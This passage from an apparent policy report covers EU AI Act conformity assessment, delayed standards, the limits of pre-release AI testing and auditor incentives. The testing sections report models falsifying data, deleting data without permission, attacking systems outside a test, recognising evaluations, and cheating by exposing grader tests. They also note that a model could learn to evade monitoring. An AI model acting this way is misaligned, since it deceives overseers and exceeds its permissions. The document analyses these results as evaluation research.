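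Before selling the system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment. Annex VI of the Act sets out "internal control", in which the developer checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body (an outside organisation that an EU state has designated) examines both and can demand further tests. Its certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III use and five for a product.

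Under either procedure, the developer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and adds the CE mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer can tell whether an outside body reviewed the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes in a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the developer planned and documented them at the first assessment.

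### Who needs an outside reviewer

Article 43 of the Act sets out which procedure applies. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

| System | Developer follows harmonised standards in full | Standards are missing, or developer follows only part |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Developer chooses internal control or a notified body | Notified body |
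| The seven other Annex III headings | Internal control | Internal control |
| Products under EU safety law | The procedure in that product's own law, which sometimes allows self-assessment | The same procedure, minus any self-assessment option that depends on following standards |

Most listed uses therefore never need an outside reviewer. A company that sells software to rank job applicants, score borrowers or mark exams assesses its own product whether or not standards exist. In this respect the EU's system resembles the one BSA wants for America. The main differences are that the European developer assesses its system against binding requirements and, for most of these uses, must register it in an EU database before selling it. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the seven headings without new legislation, after considering how well internal control has worked and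 whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Biometrics covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people into categories by their physical traits. A company that sells stadium owners software for picking out faces in a crowd may assess that software itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or a substitute issued by the Commission. If neither exists, or if the company has applied only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body. The same applies to any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction. When the customer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

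The 2026 amendments did not change these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43, which deals with products. The new paragraph keeps a similar principle. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards for the product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may skip that assessment only if it has also followed standards, or the Commission's substitute, covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

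The European rule makes sense if the purpose of a standard is to make self-assessment trustworthy. An inspector can check the stadium software's file to see whether the developer used the method the standard prescribes. If there is no standard, the developer has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and benefits from a lenient interpretation, so the Act requires someone else to assess the system too.

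BSA's worry about lenient auditors still applies under this rule, because a private developer may choose its notified body. Supervision under the Act is meant to limit this risk. National authorities designate and monitor the bodies, the Commission can investigate doubts about their competence, and each body must tell the others which certificates it has refused or withdrawn. That makes it harder for a developer that fails with one body to go to another that doesn't know about the failure.

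### Common specifications as a fallback

If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission issue common specifications, which are technical rules that carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission can do this only if the standards bodies refused its request for standards, missed the deadline, or produced standards that departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable period.

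A developer that departs from a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications are harder to ignore than standards. The Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

The Commission can hardly fall back on common specifications while the standards bodies keep promising drafts. In explaining the 2026 delay, the European Parliament and Council listed common specifications as late, along with standards and guidance.

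### How the deadlines moved

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later.

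In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties would have started within six months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products once the Commission had decided that standards and other compliance tools were available. The proposal also set latest start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, in case the decision came late or never came.

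Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the conditional mechanism and kept only those latest dates. The amending regulation appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties would have begun. It postponed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months and those for products by 12.

The two designs differ more in what happens if the standards arrive early than in how long the standards bodies can delay the law. Under the proposal, a decision in January 2027 could have brought hiring software under the rules by July. Under the adopted text, those rules start in December 2027 whether the standards have been ready for a year or are still missing. Companies can plan around the fixed date, and officials no longer have to decide whether the available standards are good enough for the law to begin, but the public lost the possibility of an earlier start.

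The delay also exempts some systems for much longer than 16 months. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment. A company could launch an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it for years, provided it makes no significant change to the design. Tools intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Many AI developers revise their products often and will lose the exemption quickly, but the rule gives them a reason to delay revisions, including ones that would make a system safer.

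### Standards and notified bodies at the end of 2026

By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the harmonised standards, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. The European Parliament's timeline lists the rest as still in development. The Commission's request also covers data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These are the subjects where someone reviewing the product itself most needs a method.

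A standard published by the standards bodies creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Even then, a quality management standard covers the developer's procedures, which the Act treats separately from the requirements for the system. If the stadium company followed such a standard fully, it would still need a notified body to assess its face recognition software.

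The European Parliament and Council's second reason for the postponement was that national governments had been slow to set up authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, although the rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025. Their regulation is meant to make reviewers available sooner. An organisation that already assesses products such as medical devices can now submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and the relevant product law, where the product law provides for a single application. If its existing designation shows that it meets certain AI Act requirements for notified bodies, it can also assess the AI in those products straight away, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

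This shortcut doesn't help with biometrics, because a notified body for biometrics must be designated under the AI Act itself. If the standards are still missing in December 2027 and no notified body is qualified for biometrics, the stadium company will have no ordinary way to launch a new system lawfully. Compulsory outside review then acts as a temporary ban, however good the product is. The Act allows short-term exemptions for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, but a stadium operator would rarely have such a reason.

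### The Ombudsman's inquiry into how the standards are written

A cited standard largely determines what "appropriate" means in practice, so it matters who writes it. The drafting is mostly closed to the public. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group objected that nobody had to publish the names of JTC 21's members or the interests they represent, that the minutes were not public, and that, in the words of the Ombudsman's summary, "big technology companies prevail". When the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials replied that they held no documents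 showing them.

During the dispute, the Commission began to describe its responsibility more broadly. In a letter to the group, the European Commission (2025) had written that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce and could only endorse or reject finished standards. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of standards work. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. It reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, that the standards bodies must report to it every six months, and that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It still maintained that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard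 follows the law.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the bodies to be more open. Two days later, the Ombudsman published these suggestions in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). They do not bind the Commission, and the Commission has limited power over how private bodies run their meetings.

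### Whether the law should have waited

The case for delay is that developers should not have to obey rules they cannot test themselves against. A small firm selling applicant-ranking software in August 2026 would have had to guess what level of accuracy the authorities would accept, pay for tests and paperwork based on that guess, and perhaps start again once a standard appeared. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the same rules differently. The European Parliament and Council relied on both concerns and judged that keeping the original date did not justify the likely rise in costs.

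The opposing reading is that the EU let the standards bodies decide when a law takes effect. Two private organisations missed two deadlines, and the legislature postponed its own. Some of the companies that the duties will bind have employees on the committee and benefit from delay. This incentive doesn't prove that anyone stalled, and writing testable rules for such varied systems is hard enough to explain a long delay. Still, the first standard was published three years and five months after the first request, which is a warning to American legislators who are told to wait for consensus.

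The Act did not require the delay. Developers in seven of the eight Annex III areas could have assessed their systems against the Act's general wording, and biometric developers could have gone to notified bodies if enough had been designated. Legislators treated standards as a condition for enforcing the duties, although the Act had made them only an easier way to comply. But the EU also had too few national authorities to enforce the duties, so its experience doesn't show that missing standards alone would have made those duties unworkable.

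Postponement also failed to satisfy those who think the rules themselves are too heavy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provide more time. If the requirements are the problem, new standards may clarify them without making them much cheaper to meet.

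### Duties that applied in the meantime

The postponement covered the rules for high-risk systems, including the requirements that post-market monitoring would check them against. Much of the rest of the Act took effect on schedule. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight prohibitions that have applied since February 2025, including bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

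Since August 2026, developers have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, so the medical chatbot must identify itself. Providers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect, although those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Existing product and data protection laws applied throughout.

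The duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are the hardest to reconcile with the argument that rules must wait for standards. They have applied since August 2025, and fines became possible a year later, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It relies on a code of practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance but which gives them no presumption of conformity. By contrast, the same Act gave sellers of hiring software another 16 months to comply, partly because their standard was late.

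## What testing before release can establish

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because developers had no agreed way to test against them. BSA's third premise is that, without standards, tests before release do not give reliable, repeatable results. How far this is true depends on what a reviewer has to confirm, because some claims about an AI system take an afternoon to check while others may be impossible to test.

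### Five claims, from easiest to hardest

The developer of the medical chatbot might ask a reviewer to confirm any of these claims.

| Claim | For the medical chatbot | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The developer has a written plan for emergencies | Reading the plan |
| A safeguard is installed | A filter blocks advice to exceed the maximum dose of a drug | Finding the filter in the launch version and triggering it |
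| A capability is present | The chatbot can recognise a stroke from a description | A clear demonstration, repeated a few times to exclude luck |
| A capability is absent | The chatbot cannot give usable instructions for making a poison | Ruling out every way that a user might obtain them |
| Harm in use will be rare | Fewer than one conversation in a million ends in a dangerous dose | Knowing how the chatbot performs in the conversations that real users will have |

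One example can show that a document, a safeguard or a capability exists. To show that a capability is absent, the reviewer has to test every phrasing, language and tool that a user might try. To show that harm will be rare, the reviewer also needs to know how often each situation will arise and what people will do with the system's answers.

Claims that are easy to confirm, such as that a developer has a written plan or a filter, are less useful to a buyer than they may seem, because staff can ignore the plan and users can get around the filter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards of the most advanced systems in 2025 and found a way past every one of them, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). It is much harder to confirm that nobody can bypass a filter than to confirm that the filter exists,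 because the tester must show that there is no way around it.

Tests are most useful for showing that a model has a capability. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is enough to prove that it has the capability despite the seven failures.

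A low score is much weaker evidence that a capability is missing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one reasoning test with the standard set-up, but Buntz (2026) reports that it got almost everything right when connected to the test through different software. A reviewer who used only the standard set-up would have missed more than a third of what the model could do on that test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, prompts and tools, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature.

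Careful developers limit their claims about a model's abilities to the tests they ran. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in two web browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested".

### How much a clean result proves

Testers need only one dangerous answer to prove that a chatbot can give them. If they get ten thousand safe answers instead, they have proved only that dangerous ones are fairly uncommon in response to questions of that kind.

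Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how common dangerous answers could be when a test finds none. If a chatbot has a probability *p* of answering any one question dangerously, the chance that it gives no dangerous answers to *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, since a chatbot with any higher failure rate would get through the test without a dangerous answer less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

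With 10,000 questions and no failures, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, that rate would mean up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show this. To bring the bound down to 100 a day, the reviewer would need three million questions without a failure. At one answer a minute, a doctor would take about 25 working years to grade them.

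The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, the reviewer has closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent. NIST argues in its document AI 800-3 that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a model for analysing the results.

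The results of a test can depend heavily on the prompt. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave to Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent). In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the failure rate with that prompt is probably below 0.015 per cent. If Apollo had used only the second prompt, it would have missed a fault that appears when users leave out the explanation.

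Reviewers need different tests for finding failures and for estimating how often they occur. To find failures, OpenAI uses conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. To estimate frequency, OpenAI had Astra produce the next turn in 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of the tasks (0.063 per cent). It raised 73 flags for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks.

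This is about as close to real use as a test before release can get, but OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and another model simulated the tools' responses. To check the realism, OpenAI gave a model pairs of one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would have meant it could not tell them apart.

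### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

Reviewers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, to find out whether the chatbot is unbiased or harmless. The score is informative only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning it measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48 per cent of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half the papers gave evidence of construct validity.

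One example is a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from an exam that doesn't allow calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Medical exam questions may similarly mislead a reviewer of the chatbot. They describe symptoms clearly and have one right answer, whereas a frightened user may leave out the most important symptom.

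The review covers only benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024, and specialist evaluators' private tests may be better or worse. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests meant to measure the same trait ranked the models in a similar order. Safety tests often did not. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model, so a hospital could mistake a chatbot's reasoning ability for fairness.

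Weak agreement between two bias tests supports BSA's third premise, since two competent reviewers could use reputable tests and rank the same chatbots differently. It does not prove that either test is bad, because their designers may have had different, equally sensible ideas of bias.

An agreed standard would solve only part of this problem. If a standards body told everyone to use BBQ accuracy, reviewers would get matching results but might still learn little about bias. It takes research to find out whether a test is any good.

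### Tests that wear out

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was nearly a standard test of how well AI models program. It has 500 problems, each based on a fault that programmers had already fixed in open-source software. A model solves a problem if its fix passes automatic checks that it cannot see. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each problem, and developers across the industry began to report their models' scores.

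OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty checks as one of two reasons. The company audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59 per cent). Some checks rejected correct fixes over details such as the name of a function, and others looked for features that the problem description never mentioned. If those 82 problems were impossible to solve honestly, the highest fair score on the test would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

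The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for at least some problems. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which showed less contamination. But the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes patches to stop models from gaming that test, and warns that more powerful models may find other ways to game it.

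A test also becomes less informative when models get too good at it. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saturated AISI's hacking tests, which could then no longer measure the full extent of the models' abilities.

Publishing a standard test lets all reviewers apply it, but developers may then train on it, deliberately or not. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants reviewers to wait for such a test. A standards body could publish the method and keep the questions secret, as exam boards do, but it would have to keep writing new questions.

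### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers usually look for this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. These figures leave out any recognition that the model did not put into words.

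A model that recognises a test can look better or worse than it is. It may follow the rules because its reasoning takes the grader into account, or break them because it treats the setting as a game. The second may have happened when AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this had affected its actions. A failure in a test therefore shows that the behaviour is possible there, but not always that it would happen in the real world.

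More realistic tests help. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of runs, a far smaller share than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or its predecessor showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misconduct than its predecessor. It therefore looks fairly solid that Astra behaved better than the older model, although Astra's exact failure rate is less certain.

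### Short reviews

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and it had fast access with the model's reasoning visible for only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), because the testing time was so short and Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. Six days after release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card, stating that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

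A short review is least reliable when it finds that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A tester can demonstrate such a capability in an hour, but needs time to try other prompts or build a better connection to the model before concluding that the model lacks it.

People also miss ordinary mistakes when they rush. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. A hospital that chose a model in the first two weeks would have relied on the wrong scores.

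### Changes after the review

A review covers only the version that the reviewer tested, and developers may soon replace it, as OpenAI did with the model behind ChatGPT. AISI's first assessment of Mythos Preview, for example, did not cover a newer version that Anthropic's partners used. AISI later tested that version, and it completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, so the result does not prove that the newer version was better.

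The product can also change while the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift. A developer might rewrite the model's standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' questions to a cheaper model. If the medical chatbot passed a review in June and gained access to users' pharmacy records in July, the June tests would not show whether it misreads those records.

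Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. Automated checks would monitor settings that change from day to day. Reviewers would therefore have to keep working after release, when evidence from real use also becomes available.

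### What deeper access adds

With black-box access, a reviewer can send questions to a system and read its answers, much as a customer would. This is enough to demonstrate a capability or a failure. But if the system refuses to explain how to make a poison, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model is unable to give instructions or a filter is blocking them.

Developers can make black-box testing more informative by giving testers a version without safeguards, which shows what could happen if a user got past every filter. They can also reveal the model's written reasoning. Testers might then see that a chatbot correctly recommended an ambulance because the question looked like an exam question about strokes, which would reassure them less than seeing the answer alone.

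Grey-box access also lets reviewers see some of the model's internal workings and the developer's records. They can then repeat a sample of the developer's tests, inspect its logs and check that they are testing the version the public will use. They might find that the developer ran its stroke test five times and published only the best result.

White-box access lets a reviewer inspect the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The reviewer can train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability appears, or examine the calculations behind an answer. These methods give much stronger evidence that an ability is absent than the model's refusal to use it does. White-box access also puts the developer's most valuable property at risk of theft, so the reviewer may have to work on secure equipment or at the company's offices.

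Even complete access to one product can mislead a reviewer about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The public chatbot may pass while a customised version with fewer filters, sold to a chain of clinics, goes untested. Or the company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any filters.

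### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues combine time, access and checking into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. For instance, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasibility and cost, as estimated in January 2026 |
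|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to one system and a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Feasible; about $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Feasible by mid-2026 with investment; $1 million or more |
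| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | "Very difficult"; possible in early 2027 at best; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Not feasible; possible in late 2027 at best; several million dollars a year |

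They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, so they may find mistakes but will probably miss fraud. They intend AAL-4 for very demanding uses, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

The dates and costs are rough, and the paper describes the costs as highly uncertain. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit if governments required such audits. But the paper also lists what each audit level would miss, which helps governments avoid paying for audits that cannot answer their questions.

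A higher level mainly reduces the risk that a company has hidden something or that the auditor has looked in the wrong place. It does much less to show that harm will be rare, because an auditor with complete access to the chatbot's developer would still be limited by the rule of three and have to guess what the public will ask.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before the model's general release. OpenAI had given METR both the final version and a version without safeguards, along with the model's full written reasoning and answers to questions about risk. This was roughly the access AAL-1 requires.

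METR mainly tested how well the model completes long software tasks by itself. It reports a "50 per cent time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR has tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 40. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

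METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and its own measurements could not establish that the model was unable to fully automate AI research. It still concluded that the model could not do so and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. For this, it had to rely on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

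A published standard would have made METR's result easier to repeat but no more informative, although BSA could cite the gap between 11 and 270 hours as proof that AI testing needs standards. METR already had a standard rule for cheating, and a second reviewer who followed it would probably have got a figure near 11 hours. METR distrusted that figure because the rule cannot show whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly.

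The assessment established that the model cheats. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared other misconduct, since this suggested the company would also notice worse behaviour. But it warned that testing before release cannot show whether a future model that behaves better is safer or has only learned to evade monitoring.

OpenAI began its staged release of the model on the day METR published, saying the US government had requested this. The Next Web (2026) reported that no American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. About 20 partners had access while the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on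 9 July.

OpenAI did not want such government-controlled access to become the norm, because it keeps useful tools from the people who need them. But it also said it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmarks cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The company used the preview partly to learn how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Twenty vetted partners could help measure this, but they could reveal little about what malicious users would do or about failures that occur once in a million uses.

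## Who the reviewers are and who pays them

OpenAI chose METR to assess GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR published the embarrassing finding that the model cheats more than any other public model it has tested. BSA's fourth premise implies that such frankness will be rare, because competent AI auditors are scarce, nobody supervises them, and companies will choose the lenient ones. Older industries provide good evidence for this last concern, including some from places where the standards were clear.

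### Why a reviewer goes easy on a paying client

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot pays an auditor $400,000 a year. The auditor will probably earn the same fee next year if its report is favourable, but may lose the client if the report is bad. Patients would gain most from a strict audit, but they neither choose nor pay the auditor. The auditor can keep the work without lying, by agreeing to a narrower scope, accepting an excuse for a missing record, or deciding that a shortfall is too small to matter.

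Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

BSA is right that missing standards make it safer for auditors to be lenient, because vague criteria make leniency harder to detect. If the chatbot must recognise 95 per cent of emergencies and doesn't, an auditor who wants to please the developer has to report a false number, which a second tester can expose. If the developer must take "reasonable steps", the auditor only has to give a generous opinion, which a stricter colleague can dispute but not disprove.

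### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollutants, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports.

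The system's rules were strict, but the plants hired and paid the auditors. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (roughly $200), much less than the cost of sampling and laboratory analysis, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups.

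| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat checks | None that the auditors knew of | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of readings, typically 10 days later |
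| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks |

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

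Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so better auditors can't explain it.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution in the reformed group had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

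The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable even with checks.

Gujarat had much of what BSA wants for AI, including numerical limits, a fixed report format, certified auditors and penalties for bad auditors. But its audits were nearly worthless until there was a change in who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Waiting for AI standards would therefore leave much of the problem in BSA's fourth premise unsolved.

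### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor's incentives look much like those of auditors in Gujarat, and a regulator could copy most of the remedy used there. It could assign auditors, pay them a fixed fee from a pool that developers fund, and hire a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. If the auditor reported that the chatbot recognised 96 per cent of 500 emergencies, and the second team found that it recognised 91 per cent of 500 similar cases, the regulator would have good reason to question the auditor, because chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

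Repeat checks would not detect a lenient choice of criterion. If the auditor's panel of doctors decided that recognising 75 per cent of strokes was enough, a second team could repeat every test and get the same numbers without learning that another panel would have demanded 95. In Gujarat, the law had already set the criterion before the audit. AI tests are also harder to repeat, because models change and scores depend on the testers' set-up.

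Assigning reviewers at random would also be difficult for frontier models because only a handful of companies build them and few organisations can assess them, whereas the researchers had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms to match. Random assignment would suit hiring tools or medical chatbots better, since many companies sell them and the testing is less specialised.

The plants also cleaned up because they feared a regulator that acted on bad readings. Honest reports about AI would do less good if nobody had the power or the will to act on them.

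### The PIP breast implants

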